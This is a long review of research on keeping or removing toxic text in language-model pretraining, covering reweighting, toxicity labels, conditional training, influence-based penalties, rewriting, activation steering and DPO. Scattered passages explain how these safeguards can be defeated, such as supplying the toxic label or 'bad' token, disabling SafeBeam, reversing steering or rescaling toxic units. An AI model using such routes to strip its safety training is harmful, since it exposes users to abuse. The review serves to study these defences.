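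A classifier that considers context should confuse reclamation with abuse less often, but web pages rarely state who wrote them, and the models that Dorn and colleagues tested did poorly even when the text gave clues. Better training labels would help, and developers could get them by telling raters which dialect a comment is probably in or by recruiting raters from the group concerned. However, Chance and colleagues found that members of the same community often disagree. Agreement beyond chance was at most 0.33 out of 1 for any question. One annotator took a tweet about wanting "a lemonade moment" as a reference to Beyoncé, while another thought it was nonsense. A developer could treat such disagreement as a reason to keep a text.

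Another remedy is to accept the filter's errors and give more weight to the text that survives. OpenAI did this in 2022 for DALL·E 2, a model that generates images from descriptions. According to OpenAI's *DALL·E 2 pre-training mitigations*, the company's filters for violent and sexual images had removed about 5% of the data, and most of the removed images did not break its rules. The filters cut the frequency of "woman" in captions by 14% and of "man" by 6%. Given the prompt "a ceo", a test model trained on the filtered images produced almost only men, while one trained on the unfiltered images produced some women.

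OpenAI illustrates its solution with a collection that is half cats and half dogs. If a filter removes 50% of the cats and 75% of the dogs, two thirds of the remaining images show cats. Counting each dog twice in training restores the balance. To do this without choosing categories by hand, OpenAI trained a classifier on equal numbers of images from the filtered and unfiltered collections to predict which collection an image came from. Each image *x* then received the weight

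*w*(*x*) = P(unfiltered | *x*) / P(filtered | *x*).

If the classifier gives an image a probability of 0.8 of coming from the unfiltered collection, the image's weight is 0.8 / 0.2 = 4, because such images are four times as common in that collection as in the filtered one. OpenAI deliberately used a weak classifier, because a strong one might have learned the filter's exact rule instead of the broad categories that the filter had thinned out. After reweighting, the frequencies of "man" and "woman" were both within 1% of their original values, and the model behaved much more like the one trained on unfiltered data on the biased examples.

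OpenAI aimed only to undo the bias that its filters had added, so any imbalance in the original images remained. Applied to the C4 figures, the method would give each surviving page of African American English about 1.6 times the weight of a White-aligned page, since 58% of African American English pages and 93.8% of White-aligned pages survived. That would restore the dialect's share of the corpus but not its full range of words, because no surviving page contains a listed word. Reclaimed slurs on the list would still be missing, however heavily the surviving pages were weighted.

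## Keeping toxic text but changing what the model learns from it

A developer can keep toxic text and label it, rewrite it, add context to it or penalise the model for predicting it. This avoids deleting words that reweighting cannot bring back. Each method has to identify toxic text, so it makes many of the same mistakes as a filter. But mislabelling text usually does less harm than wrongly deleting it, because the model still trains on the text.

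### Labels in plain words

Prabhumoye, Patwary and colleagues (2023), in *Adding Instructions during Pretraining*, tested two kinds of label at the chipmaker Nvidia. They cut their corpus into samples of 2,000 tokens and scored each one with Perspective. A score of 0.5 or more made a sample toxic, a score below 0.1 made it non-toxic, and samples in between got no label. Their first method, MEDA, puts a rounded score in front of the sample. The second, INST, puts a short statement or instruction there, chosen at random from three. Here is a very short toxic sample in each form:

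| Form | What the model reads |
|---|---|
| Unlabelled | Only an idiot would ask that. |
| MEDA | toxicity: 0.5 Only an idiot would ask that. |
| INST | This is a toxic post. Post: Only an idiot would ask that. |

A labelled non-toxic sample starts with "toxicity: 0.1" or with a phrase such as "This is a non-toxic post. Post:". The researchers left some toxic and non-toxic samples unlabelled so that the model would also learn to handle ordinary text. About 65% of all samples had no label under INST, and 79% had none under MEDA.

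Pretraining then runs as usual. Insults follow the toxic label far more often than the non-toxic one, so using the label improves the model's predictions. When the model is in use, the developer puts the non-toxic label in front of each prompt.

For comparison, the researchers trained a model on filtered data, replacing every sample that scored 0.5 or more with a non-toxic one. The table shows toxicity probability on RealToxicityPrompts.

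| Training data | 1.3 billion parameters, no label in use | 1.3 billion, non-toxic label in use | 8.3 billion, no label in use | 8.3 billion, non-toxic label in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 0.37 | – | 0.35 | – |
| Filtered | 0.31 | – | 0.28 | – |
| MEDA | 0.34 | 0.16 | not trained | not trained |
| INST | 0.34 | 0.14 | 0.30 | 0.11 |

INST reduced toxic output much more than filtering did when the label was placed in front of the prompt, but did slightly worse than filtering when the label was left out. Nearly all the benefit therefore depends on someone supplying the label every time. Stricter filtering narrowed the gap with labelled INST but did not close it. In a 357-million-parameter model, filtering at a threshold of 0.35 gave a toxicity probability of 0.23, compared with 0.15 for INST with its label.

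Coarse labels worked better than precise ones. When Prabhumoye and colleagues labeled each sample with its exact score to two decimal places, toxicity probability fell by only 7%, compared with 36% for the two rounded values. Perhaps each exact score appeared too rarely for the model to learn what it meant.

This experiment offers little support for the argument that toxic text helps a model recognise abuse. On four tests of recognising offensive posts, where 50 is chance, the 8.3-billion-parameter model scored 54.7 after ordinary training, 61.0 after filtering and 61.7 after INST, so filtering helped about as much as labelling. The smaller models scored too close to chance for their results to be informative. The filtered model was given fresh text to replace the documents removed. But when the researchers deleted toxic documents from another corpus without replacing them, recognition fell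 by 8%.

Labelling, like filtering, requires a score for every sample in the corpus and takes about as much work. These labels came from Perspective, which also scored the model's output. Hartmann and colleagues found that Perspective scored only the first 501 characters of a text. If it already did so when these labels were made, most of them describe only the opening of a sample several thousand characters long.

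Prabhumoye and colleagues acknowledge that putting the toxic label in front of a prompt would make the model write toxic text. With INST, the label is an ordinary English sentence, so a user needs no special access to add it. A company could put its own non-toxic label first, but the user's prompt might then contain the toxic one, and the researchers did not test which label would override the other.

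Such labels work because the model was trained with them, and in a model without that training the same words can have the opposite effect. *RSA-Control* (2024) reports that prompting an ordinary GPT-2 with "the text is non-toxic" made its output more toxic, probably because sentences that follow such a statement in web text can often be read as toxic.

### Conditional training

In *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (2023), Korbak, Shi and colleagues labelled each sentence rather than each sample. They scored sentences with the classifier Detoxify and put a "good" or "bad" marker in front of each one. These markers are special tokens that appear nowhere else in the corpus.

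Ordinary pretraining maximises log π(*x*), the logarithm of the probability that the model π gives to a document *x*. Conditional training maximises the probability of the sentences and their markers together:

log π(*c*₁, *x*₁, *c*₂, *x*₂, …, *c*ₙ, *x*ₙ)

Here *x*ᵢ is the *i*-th sentence and *c*ᵢ is its marker. By the rules of probability, this is a sum over the sentences of two terms:

log π(*c*ᵢ | everything before it) + log π(*x*ᵢ | *c*ᵢ and everything before that)

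The first term trains the model to predict whether the next sentence will be toxic, and the second trains it to write a sentence that matches the marker. When the model generates text, the program starts with the "good" marker and sets the probability of both markers to zero after that, so the model cannot switch to "bad" later.

Korbak and colleagues trained models with 124 million parameters on 3.3 billion tokens from the Pile. Text the models generated without a prompt had an average toxicity score of 0.0141 after ordinary training and 0.0011 after conditional training. Conditional training also matched ordinary training at predicting the last word of a passage, while filtering reduced accuracy. Using the markers only for the last half or last tenth of training worked less well than using them throughout.

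The researchers then had another language model search for prompts that would provoke abusive responses. Responses to the worst prompts scored an average of 0.96 for the ordinary model and 0.16 for the conditional one. However, the scores were still rising after ten rounds, so a more persistent attacker would probably have got higher scores.

Detoxify both labelled the sentences and scored the output. Using the same classifier for both may exaggerate the improvement, as it does for filters. Running the classifier over the corpus takes little compute compared with pretraining, because it can be much smaller than the language model.

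A company that hosts such a model can stop users from entering the "bad" marker, because it is a special token and not an English phrase. Anyone who downloads the model can enter it, and the model should then write more like the sentences marked "bad". It is hard to predict how abusive that text would be. The paper lists a threshold of 0.00056, which apparently means that a sentence counted as bad if Detoxify estimated its chance of being toxic at more than about 1 in 1,800, so many of those sentences must have been mild.

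Google used a similar method for PaLM 2, a language model it released in 2023. Korbak and colleagues say Google got good results by adding markers, known as control tokens, to only a fraction of the pretraining data. In the PaLM 2 report's abstract, which *PaperGuide* (2026) reproduces, Google claims control over toxicity "without additional overhead or impact on other capabilities". PaLM 2 would be the most important test of labelling because it was a commercial model. But *Dolma* notes that Google did not report the threshold, the length of text it scored or most details of the control tokens, so nobody outside the company can repeat the experiment.

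### Penalising toxic tokens

*IF-GUIDE* (Coalson, Bae and colleagues, 2025) keeps the corpus as it is but changes the training objective. The method first estimates which tokens in the corpus make a model more toxic, then trains the model to give those tokens a low probability.

The estimate uses influence functions, which approximate how a model's output would change if one piece of training text were given slightly more weight. The first attempt scored whole training examples and worked badly. Removing the most influential 10% of examples and retraining lowered toxicity by no more than 10%. Removing half of the examples lowered it by a third, but perplexity rose by 21%. Many high-scoring examples were mostly punctuation and common words that had little to do with abuse.

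The final version scores single tokens and compares toxic text with harmless text:

score of a token = (*g*_toxic − *g*_safe)ᵀ *H*⁻¹ ∇ log p(token)

The vector *g*_toxic is the average direction in which moving the model's parameters makes a set of toxic continuations more probable, and *g*_safe is the same for harmless ones. The last factor, ∇ log p(token), is the direction in which training on the token pushes the parameters. The matrix *H* corrects for the loss being more sensitive to some parameter changes than to others. A high score means learning to predict this token pushes the model towards toxic text and away from harmless text.

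IF-Guide then looks for tokens in the top 1% of scores, starting with the documents where they are most concentrated. It selects each one along with the token on either side, and stops when it has selected 2% of the corpus. If *T* is the set of selected tokens, training minimises

−Σ log p(tokens outside *T*) + λ Σ log p(tokens in *T*)

with λ set to 1. The first sum is the ordinary loss, and the second reverses it. A selected token with a probability of 0.1 adds −2.3 to the loss. Lowering its probability to 0.01 adds −4.6, so training favours the lower value. The model still reads the selected tokens as context for what follows, so it can learn how people reply to an insult while being trained not to write the insult.

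The researchers trained models from scratch with four passes through a billion tokens of OpenWebText. The table gives results for a model with a billion parameters.

| Training | Toxicity probability | Perplexity | LAMBADA accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.591 | 18.74 | 50.9% |
| Word list, with flagged text replaced | 0.448 | 18.48 | 49.8% |
| Detoxify filter, with flagged text replaced | 0.357 | 18.58 | 49.1% |
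| IF-Guide | 0.065 | 22.22 | 46.4% |

The claim of up to tenfold lower toxicity refers to toxicity probability, which fell by a factor of 6.8 to 10.4 across four models. The smallest model had the largest reduction, from 0.560 to 0.054. Expected maximum toxicity fell by a factor of 4.2 to 5.5. These reductions came with a clear loss of fluency, especially in the larger models. Coalson and colleagues attribute this loss to the small amount of training text. Their results with existing models may be more useful to most developers. When they applied the same penalty to those models through further training, toxicity probability fell by a factor of 3.9 to 8.3 with almost no loss of fluency.

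The researchers used Detoxify both to select the toxic and harmless examples that the influence scores rely on and to grade the output. Measured with a different classifier, trained to detect implicit hate, the billion-parameter model's toxicity probability fell from 0.563 to 0.230, a factor of 2.4. This result is probably a better guide to how much the method reduces politely worded abuse. The researchers did not test whether their models could still recognise abuse.

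Calculating influence scores takes far more computing than running a classifier. Scoring a billion tokens with a billion-parameter model took 145 hours on one high-end graphics processor. A 160-million-parameter model and some shortcuts cut this to 7.5 hours, and the selected tokens worked about as well. At that rate, a trillion tokens would take about 7,500 processor-hours, which a large developer could manage. But Coalson and colleagues consider the method impractical for commercial models with hundreds of billions of parameters, and nobody knows whether the small model could select the right tokens for one that large.

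IF-Guide adds no label that a user could supply, but users can still write hostile prompts. When the researchers added suffixes optimised to provoke abuse, their model produced toxic text for 22% of prompts, compared with about 40% for an ordinary model. Someone who can alter the model's internal values, called activations, has a stronger attack. In one test, steering the activations against the learned direction raised toxicity probability to 1.0. That result is hard to reconcile with the paper's description of models trained this way as lacking toxic representations.

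### Rewriting toxic text

Shao and colleagues, who had a language model rewrite hateful text instead of deleting it, describe their method as locating and rewriting toxic spans, but no separate step marks the offensive words in the original. The rewriting model instead avoids toxic words as it produces the new version:

1. Fine-tune a small model, with half a billion parameters, on hate speech, so that it favours abusive wording.
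2. Ask a larger model, with 3 billion parameters, to rewrite the text acceptably.
3. Before each token of the rewrite, compare the two models' predictions. Find the tokens that the abusive model favours most strongly relative to the larger one, and lower their scores in the larger model. The more the models disagree, the more tokens this affects and the larger the reduction.
4. Produce 18 versions at different levels of randomness, and keep the one with the highest value of λ(1 − toxicity) + (1 − λ) × similarity. Detoxify measures toxicity, and another model measures similarity of meaning to the original.

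With λ at 0.5, a version with a toxicity of 0.05 and a similarity of 0.70 scores 0.825. It beats a version that is closer to the original, with a similarity of 0.90, but has a toxicity of 0.30 and scores 0.80.

The researchers fine-tuned existing models on 640 rewritten texts and tested them with prompts from ToxiGen. For the kinds of hate the rewritten texts covered, toxicity probability fell from 0.54 to 0.18 for GPT2-XL and from 0.59 to 0.16 for LLaMA2-7B. (The abstract gives GPT2-XL's fall as 0.42 to 0.18, but 0.42 is the score of the best competing methods.) Accuracy on general knowledge questions dropped by one point for GPT2-XL and two for LLaMA2-7B, and the variety of word pairs in the output dropped by about half.

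Fine-tuning on 640 short rewritten texts is very different from pretraining on a rewritten corpus. The models had already learned from ordinary web text, and 640 short texts can change how a model writes without changing much of what it knows. The study also has no comparison with a model fine-tuned on 640 ordinary harmless texts, so the rewriting may not account for all of the improvement.

The published examples show that rewriting can change a sentence's meaning or leave a hateful claim in place. In one, a writer's obscene complaint that foreigners infuriate him becomes a statement that foreigners "just don't bother me". In another, a threat to stab the members of a Muslim family becomes a wish to "intervene harshly", with no mention of their religion. A third sentence, which uses a slur to claim that Jews are in charge, becomes "the Jews have taken control", which keeps the conspiracy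 theory without the slur.

The last example is the most worrying because a filter might have caught the slur in the original but could miss the rewritten sentence, and a model trained on that sentence may learn to express the same hatred politely. The first two examples would teach a model little about real abuse. Shao and colleagues acknowledge that rewriting can weaken sarcasm, emotion and tone, and that they relied mainly on automatic measures of quality. Producing 18 versions of each text would also take a lot of computation for a large corpus, though only flagged texts would need it. The finished corpus contains no label that a user could exploit.

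### Adding context

Shao and colleagues try to keep what a toxic text says and change only its wording. *Safety Pretraining* adds an explanation of why the content is harmful. It covers unsafe text in general, including fraud, violence and abuse.

Two classifiers each give every document a safety score from 0 (safe) to 5, and the higher score counts, so that fewer harmful documents are missed. A language model with 8 billion parameters then rewrites unsafe documents in one of 12 styles, such as a podcast or a classroom lesson. The most harmful documents, with scores of 4 or 5, are also rewritten both as conversations in which an assistant refuses a harmful request and explains why, and as articles that teach a moral lesson.

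One example starts from a web page showing a postcard of the 1920 lynchings in Duluth, Minnesota. The new version is a conversation in which a child asks about the picture and a parent explains that it shows a painful part of the country's history connected to racism. That gives a model more moral context than the original caption. But the published opening of the conversation leaves out the place, the date and the fact that such postcards were popular souvenirs. A model trained only on that version would learn that lynching was wrong but little about how openly people celebrated it.

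The last part of the method is to insert a tag meaning "potentially unsafe content" at random points in harmful documents. The model learns to predict the tag as it would any other token, so a high probability for the tag is a sign that the text may be unsafe. A search procedure called SafeBeam uses this probability as the model writes. It keeps ten possible continuations and discards the half most likely to lead to the tag.

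In models with 1.7 billion parameters, the full set of measures reduced the share of harmful requests that succeeded from 38.8% to 8.4%. Performance on standard benchmarks did not fall, though the models refused somewhat more harmless requests. Since the measures include new text, refusals and a different way of generating output, the overall reduction does not show how much the added context contributed.

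Producing the rewritten text, about 100 billion tokens, takes considerable computing. As a rule of thumb, a model needs 2 arithmetic operations per parameter to write a token and 6 to train on one. Writing that much text with an 8-billion-parameter model would therefore take about a quarter of the computing needed to pretrain a 1.7-billion-parameter model on 600 billion tokens. The proportion would be much smaller for a larger model trained on the same text.

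A user who put the tag in a prompt would probably make the model more likely to produce harmful text, because the tag came before such text in training. A company hosting the model could remove the tag from prompts, but anyone running a downloaded copy could enter the tag or switch off SafeBeam.

### When to introduce rewritten text

Sam and colleagues tested when in pretraining to introduce the same materials. They trained 1.7-billion-parameter models on 600 billion tokens, adding the rewritten text and refusals from the start, after 20% of training or after 60%. Until then, each model trained only on safe text, and a fourth model did so throughout. Some versions also included the tag.

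The best time to introduce the new material depended on how the model generated text. With ordinary sampling, models that first received it 20% or 60% of the way through training complied with the fewest harmful requests, both before and after post-training. With SafeBeam, introducing it at the start of training worked best, probably because the model had longer to learn what the tag meant.

The researchers then fine-tuned the models on school mathematics problems, which contain nothing harmful but can still weaken a model's safety training. The models differed most clearly at this stage. With ordinary sampling, the model that first received the material after 20% of training was the safest. With SafeBeam, starting early was again best. Introducing the material early did not seem to reduce ability, since average scores on general benchmarks ranged only from 35.6% to 37.2% and the model that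 had received it from the start scored highest.

Sam and colleagues suggest that a model may need to learn ordinary language before safety lessons can work, but they did not test this explanation. An earlier start also meant more rewritten text and more refusals. The amount alone cannot explain the results with ordinary sampling, because the model that received the most was not the safest. The researchers seem to have pretrained each version only once, and the variation they report for these safety tests comes from generating text several times with the same model, so the difference between starting at 20% and at 60% could be due to chance. A developer concerned mainly with abuse would also need to repeat the experiment with a test of toxic generation.

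## Keeping toxic text and suppressing toxic output afterwards

A developer can also leave toxic text in the training data unaltered and rely on later measures to keep abuse out of the finished model's output. On this view, a base model's toxicity matters less than how easily the developer can reduce it. Kenneth Li and three colleagues at Harvard go further, arguing in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* that adding toxic text to the pretraining corpus makes toxicity easier to suppress, so the finished model can end up less toxic than one trained on clean text.

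### Why a rare concept may be hard to suppress

As a model processes text, each layer produces a list of numbers called activations. Models seem to represent many concepts as directions in the space of these numbers. For example, the further the activations lie along the direction for rudeness, the more strongly rudeness is present. But a model has far more concepts than its activations have dimensions, so the directions cannot all be at right angles to one another. Researchers call this superposition. Pushing the activations along one direction therefore also moves them along others.

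Li and colleagues measure the problem with what they call entanglement. If *v*ᵢ is the direction for concept *i*, with length 1, its entanglement is its largest overlap with any other concept's direction:

*E*ᵢ = max |*v*ᵢ · *v*ⱼ|, taken over all *j* other than *i*

The overlap is 0 for directions at right angles and 1 for directions on the same line. The formula ignores the sign because two opposite directions interfere as much as two identical ones. If the direction for toxicity overlaps by 0.43 with the direction for medical vocabulary, moving the activations 10 units away from toxicity also moves them 4.3 units along the medical direction, and the model may write worse about medicine.

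Some overlap is unavoidable. With *N* concepts in *M* dimensions, where *N* is larger than *M*, a result called the Welch bound says that the highest entanglement is at least

√((*N* − *M*) / ((*N* − 1)*M*)).

For 12 concepts in 4 dimensions this gives √(8 / 44), or about 0.43. The bound limits the worst overlap, but individual concepts can do better or worse. Three evenly spaced directions in a plane each have an entanglement of 0.5. If two of them move close together, the third can be almost at right angles to both. The third concept is then easy to adjust, but the other two are hard to separate.

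To test the hypothesis that rare concepts end up the most entangled, Li and colleagues trained tiny models with four-dimensional activations on artificial sequences. There were three sources with four distinct sequences each, which makes 12 features. The researchers varied one source's share of the data and trained ten models on each mixture. When that source was rare, its features were more entangled than the others. As its share grew, their entanglement fell towards the average of the rest, about 0.8. Even well-represented features were therefore much more entangled than the bound requires.

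A corpus like C4 contains little toxic text, so by analogy a model trained on it may represent toxicity with directions that it also uses for more common concepts. Suppressing toxicity would then damage those concepts too, and adding toxic text to the training data should reduce the damage.

### Adding 4chan posts to C4

The main experiment used the open model OLMo-1B. Li and colleagues trained every model on the same amount of C4, about 20 billion tokens, and added posts from 4chan's "politically incorrect" board, which they treat as almost completely toxic. They raised the posts' share of the training data from 0% to 25% in steps of 5%, which increased the total from 20.1 to 25.7 billion tokens, and trained two models on each mixture.

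Li and colleagues first examined the models' activations with probes. A probe is a simple classifier that predicts from part of a model's activations whether the text the model has just processed is toxic. If it succeeds, that part of the model carries information about toxicity in a form that is easy to use. They fitted a probe to each of the 384 attention heads, the components that carry information from earlier words to later ones. They used 8,960 human-labelled ToxiGen statements and kept a fifth for testing.

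The probes were more accurate on average in the model trained with 25% 4chan text than in the one trained without any. The difference was small, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.67 to 1.18 percentage points, but more heads in the 4chan model had very accurate probes. Those heads matter most because a developer can adjust only them. The interval is based on differences between heads, so it does not measure how much the result would vary if someone trained the models again.

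A second check suggests that the 4chan model still represented toxicity crudely. Li and colleagues fitted probes on Jigsaw's labelled comments and listed the 50 vocabulary items closest to the best probe's direction. About 11 were toxic for the 4chan model and about 6 for the clean one. The 4chan model's list includes "stupid" and "worst", but also "Jew" and "Jews", and the clean model's list includes "Gay". Both directions may partly represent mentions of a group, not just abuse of it. Steering a model away from such a direction could also make it less likely to write about the group at all.

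The larger models also provide only indirect evidence for the theory, because Li and colleagues measured entanglement only in the tiny ones. An accurate probe shows that toxic and harmless text are easy to separate, but the toxicity direction could still overlap substantially with the directions for other concepts.

### How activation steering works

The method that Li and colleagues mainly tested is a form of activation steering called inference-time intervention. It leaves the model's parameters alone and changes its activations while it writes:

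1. Fit a probe to every attention head, as above.
2. Choose the heads with the most accurate probes (30 of the 384 in this experiment).
3. For each chosen head, find the direction that leads from toxic text to harmless text.
4. Each time the model produces a token, shift the output of those heads along that direction.

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *CausalDetox*, write the shift for one head as

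*z* → *z* + *α s v*

where *z* is the head's output, *v* is the direction towards harmless text, *s* is the usual spread of the head's outputs along that direction, and *α* is the strength. Li and colleagues used strengths of 4 (weak), 8 (medium) and 12 (strong). If *v* has length 1, weak steering moves a head's output by four times its usual spread.

They also tried a written instruction to be respectful and unbiased, and two kinds of post-training: supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model on example answers, and direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains it to favour the better of two answers. The researchers then had the models continue 3,000 prompts from ToxiGen and 3,000 from RealToxicityPrompts, and scored the continuations with Perspective.

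### Results with 10% toxic text

The table compares the clean models with those trained on 10% 4chan text. Toxicity scores run from 0 to 100. Loss is measured on ordinary web text, and a rise suggests that a method has damaged the model.

| Pretraining text and later treatment | Toxicity on ToxiGen | Toxicity on RealToxicityPrompts | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean, untreated | 41.40 | 31.15 | 2.60 |
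| Clean, instruction | 32.12 | 31.00 | 2.62 |
| Clean, weak steering | 36.30 | 24.83 | 2.63 |
| Clean, medium steering | 28.31 | 20.41 | 2.72 |
| Clean, strong steering | 19.82 | 13.33 | 2.88 |
| 10% toxic, untreated | 49.50 | 46.08 | 2.62 |
| 10% toxic, instruction | 29.07 | 24.84 | 2.62 |
| 10% toxic, weak steering | 16.25 | 20.09 | 2.65 |
| 10% toxic, medium steering | 8.19 | 14.28 | 2.85 |
| 10% toxic, strong steering | 2.63 | 7.11 | 3.23 |

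Without treatment, the model trained on toxic text was more toxic than the clean model, scoring 49.50 on ToxiGen compared with 41.40. Weak steering reversed the order, lowering toxicity to 16.25 for the model trained on toxic text and 36.30 for the clean one, with almost the same loss. The written instruction also worked better on the model trained on toxic text, lowering its toxicity on RealToxicityPrompts from 46.08 to 24.84 while leaving the clean model's almost unchanged.

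With steering, toxicity fell as the share of 4chan text rose to 10%, then increased at higher shares, though it stayed below that of the steered clean model. The theory does not explain this reversal, and there was no evidence in the tiny models that a concept becomes harder to adjust when it is too common.

Li and colleagues also compared their method with MEDA and INST, the plain-language labels described earlier. INST matched strong steering of the clean model on ToxiGen (18.99) but hardly helped on RealToxicityPrompts (30.09). In the original experiments, INST had cut toxicity on those prompts by more than half, so the comparison may not be a fair test of labelling.

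In a final test, an automated attack searched for prompts that would make the models comply with 200 harmful requests. It succeeded about 80% of the time against both unsteered models. Under strong steering, it succeeded 46% of the time against the clean model and 38.5% against the one trained on toxic text. With 200 requests, the difference between the two steered models could be due to chance.

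### Results after fine-tuning and preference training

Few companies steer activations in their products, so the results for ordinary post-training may matter more.

| Share of 4chan text | Fine-tuning: ToxiGen | Fine-tuning: RealToxicityPrompts | Fine-tuning: loss | DPO: ToxiGen | DPO: RealToxicityPrompts | DPO: loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 39.27 | 28.00 | 2.68 | 38.86 | 29.67 | 2.71 |
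| 5% | 38.40 | 26.21 | 2.69 | 33.91 | 19.85 | 2.70 |
| 10% | 37.62 | 25.78 | 2.71 | 27.45 | 13.02 | 2.73 |
| 15% | 37.45 | 25.81 | 2.73 | 26.88 | 13.19 | 2.74 |
| 20% | 38.20 | 26.39 | 2.75 | 29.34 | 15.97 | 2.75 |

With supervised fine-tuning, 10% toxic text lowered toxicity by about two points on either test, which is too little to matter much. With DPO, toxicity on RealToxicityPrompts fell much further, from 29.67 to 13.02, and the loss rose by only 0.02. The DPO result is probably the best evidence in the paper, because the method is standard and the model got only slightly worse.

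But the clean model is a weak baseline. DPO barely changed it, perhaps because the preference data, a general collection called UltraFeedback, did not target toxicity. Other researchers have more than halved the toxicity of a smaller model trained on ordinary web text, using pairs of toxic and harmless sentences. If better preference data did the same for the clean OLMo model, much of the advantage of toxic pretraining might disappear.

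### How far the experiment supports the argument

The same steering strength can affect two models differently, so it is fairest to compare models with a similar loss. The model trained on toxic text had a loss of 2.85 under medium steering, and the clean model had a loss of 2.88 under strong steering. At those settings, the model trained on toxic text was far less toxic on ToxiGen (8.19 against 19.82) but slightly more toxic on RealToxicityPrompts (14.28 against 13.33). Under weak steering, it roughly matched the clean model under medium steering on RealToxicityPrompts (20.09 against 20.41), with a somewhat lower loss. The large advantage is therefore confined to ToxiGen. Li and colleagues fitted their main probes on ToxiGen statements, so if they steered with the same probes, the method had been tuned to that test.

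The paper says that the model trained on toxic text, when weakly steered, was less toxic than every baseline and had the lowest loss, but its figures do not support this. The clean model under strong steering scored 13.33 on RealToxicityPrompts, well below the 20.09 of the weakly steered model, and several baselines had a lower loss.

Strong steering produced the lowest toxicity, but it badly damaged the model trained on toxic text. The model's loss rose from 2.62 to 3.23, equivalent to perplexity rising from about 14 to 25. The clean model's loss rose by only 0.28 under the same setting, less than half as much. If training on toxic text had made toxicity less entangled, one would expect steering to damage this model less than the clean one. The same setting may have shifted this model more, since the size of the shift depends on how widely a head's outputs vary, but nobody has checked.

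The most serious gap is that Li and colleagues did not run a control that added the same amount of harmless forum text, to see whether it would have a similar effect. The models trained on toxic text were also trained on more text overall, and the extra text came from a forum. The researchers did compare models trained on equal numbers of tokens, but only on a test of general knowledge.

Such a control would test a simpler explanation, that abuse disappears as a side effect of moving the model away from the style of a forum. Posts on 4chan differ from web pages in many ways besides abuse, such as length, slang and tone, so a model trained on both may learn to keep the two styles apart. Steering, a formal instruction or preference training could then push it away from the forum style. This cannot fully explain the results, because a model that only returned to the style of C4 should be about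 as toxic as the clean model, and the steered models were much less toxic than that. But abusive pages in C4 may resemble forum posts closely enough for the model to avoid both.

The experiment's scale also limits what a developer can conclude from it, because current models are much larger and learn from hundreds of times as much text. Li and colleagues chose 10% using the same tests whose results they reported, and they say other developers would have to find the right share by experiment. For a corpus of 10 trillion tokens, 10% would be a trillion tokens of abuse, more than anyone is likely to collect.

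The smallest amount of extremely toxic text added in the experiment was 5%, whereas toxic pages make up about 4% of raw Common Crawl even on a broad definition that includes sexual content. The results are therefore better evidence about adding abuse to a corpus than about leaving in what is already there, so the paper's claim to give "a definitive answer" on filtering is too strong.

Because Perspective misses most implicit hate of the kind in ToxiGen, a model that scores 2.63 may still express prejudice politely.

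### Preference training leaves the toxic machinery in place

Li and colleagues took much of their inspiration from *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms* (Lee, Bai and colleagues, 2024), which investigated what DPO changes inside a model. The study used GPT-2 medium, which has 355 million parameters and 24 layers, each containing 4,096 small units. A unit compares the current activations with a fixed pattern, its key, and if they match, adds another fixed pattern, its value, to the activations. Each value makes certain words more likely.

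To find the units that promote abuse, Lee and colleagues trained a probe on Jigsaw's comments and looked for values that pointed in the same direction as the probe. Some promoted swear words, and others promoted words such as "hypocritical" and "arrogant". Subtracting one of these values from the activations lowered average toxicity on 1,199 especially provocative prompts from 0.453 to 0.305, so the values contribute to toxic output.

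They then applied DPO. For each prompt there is a preferred continuation *y*₊ and a rejected one *y*₋, and training minimises

−log σ( *β* [ log (π(*y*₊) / π₀(*y*₊)) − log (π(*y*₋) / π₀(*y*₋)) ] )

Here π is the model in training, π₀ is the original model, *β* is a constant, and σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The loss falls as the preferred continuation becomes more likely, relative to the rejected one, than it was under the original model. Lee and colleagues made 24,576 pairs of toxic and harmless continuations of Wikipedia sentences, but the model stopped improving after about 6,000. Toxicity fell to 0.208, while perplexity rose slightly, from 21.7 to 23.3.

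The parameters had hardly changed. Each set still pointed in almost exactly the same direction as before, and the toxic value vectors were intact. But many tiny changes in earlier layers added up to a shift in the activations, which now matched the toxic units' keys less often. After the prompt "Holy", for example, the model now favoured "cow" over a swear word.

Lee and colleagues confirmed this by reversing the training's effect. They multiplied the keys of seven toxic units by ten, so that the units responded to a wider range of activations. Toxicity returned to 0.458, slightly above its original level, and perplexity stayed the same. DPO had trained the model to avoid activating the toxic units but had not removed them.

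Supporters of filtering can cite this result because it suggests that post-training only hides what a model has learned, and that a developer who wants a model without the mechanisms that produce toxic text should keep abusive text out of pretraining. Li and colleagues argue instead that if post-training cannot remove these mechanisms, a developer may as well make them distinct enough to control.

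Each conclusion needs something that Lee and colleagues did not test. The case for filtering assumes that a model trained on filtered text would lack toxic units, but filters miss a good deal of abuse, and models can form insults from ordinary words. The case for retention assumes that a clearer representation will be used only to suppress toxicity. But the same direction works both ways, and anyone who can alter the activations can switch the steering off or reverse it. (Later fine-tuning can also undo safeguards, even by accident.)

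*How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* (Yang, Sondej and colleagues, 2024), which Lee co-authored, later corrected part of the account. The researchers took four models of up to 8 billion parameters and set each original model's most toxic units to the activity they had after DPO. This reproduced only 2.5% to 24% of DPO's effect, with the highest figure for GPT-2 medium. Between 52% and 58% of all units contributed less to toxicity after DPO and the rest contributed more, so the reduction was the net result.

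The parameters still changed very little, so the finding that DPO does not erase what a model has learned still holds. But the idea that a developer could remove or isolate a few toxic units does not hold in larger models. Yang and colleagues also showed that models pretrained on ordinary corpora can respond well to DPO with targeted pairs. Average toxicity fell from 0.496 to 0.241 in Llama 3.1 8B and from 0.507 to 0.191 in Mistral 7B.

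### Related experiments from 2025 and 2026

No published study seems to have repeated the 4chan experiment with harmless forum text as a control. In the closest substitute, *Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026), Lu, Tang and Cavallaro finished pretraining one partly trained OLMo model with a billion parameters in six ways, each with 500 million tokens from a different source. Five of the sources were ordinary web text, web text filtered differently, writing about values and AI behaviour, mathematics, and synthetic educational text. The sixth contained harmful scenarios with unsafe draft answers and criticism of them. All six models then went through the same post-training.

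After supervised fine-tuning, the six models performed almost identically. DPO on general preference data then made them refuse fewer harmful requests. The refusal rate fell by 32.2 percentage points in the model that had finished pretraining on ordinary web text and by 24.0 points in the one that had seen harmful scenarios. The other sources gave little or no protection against this drop. The harmful scenarios helped only when they came last in pretraining, and the effect almost disappeared when they were a tiny fraction of the text the model had already seen.

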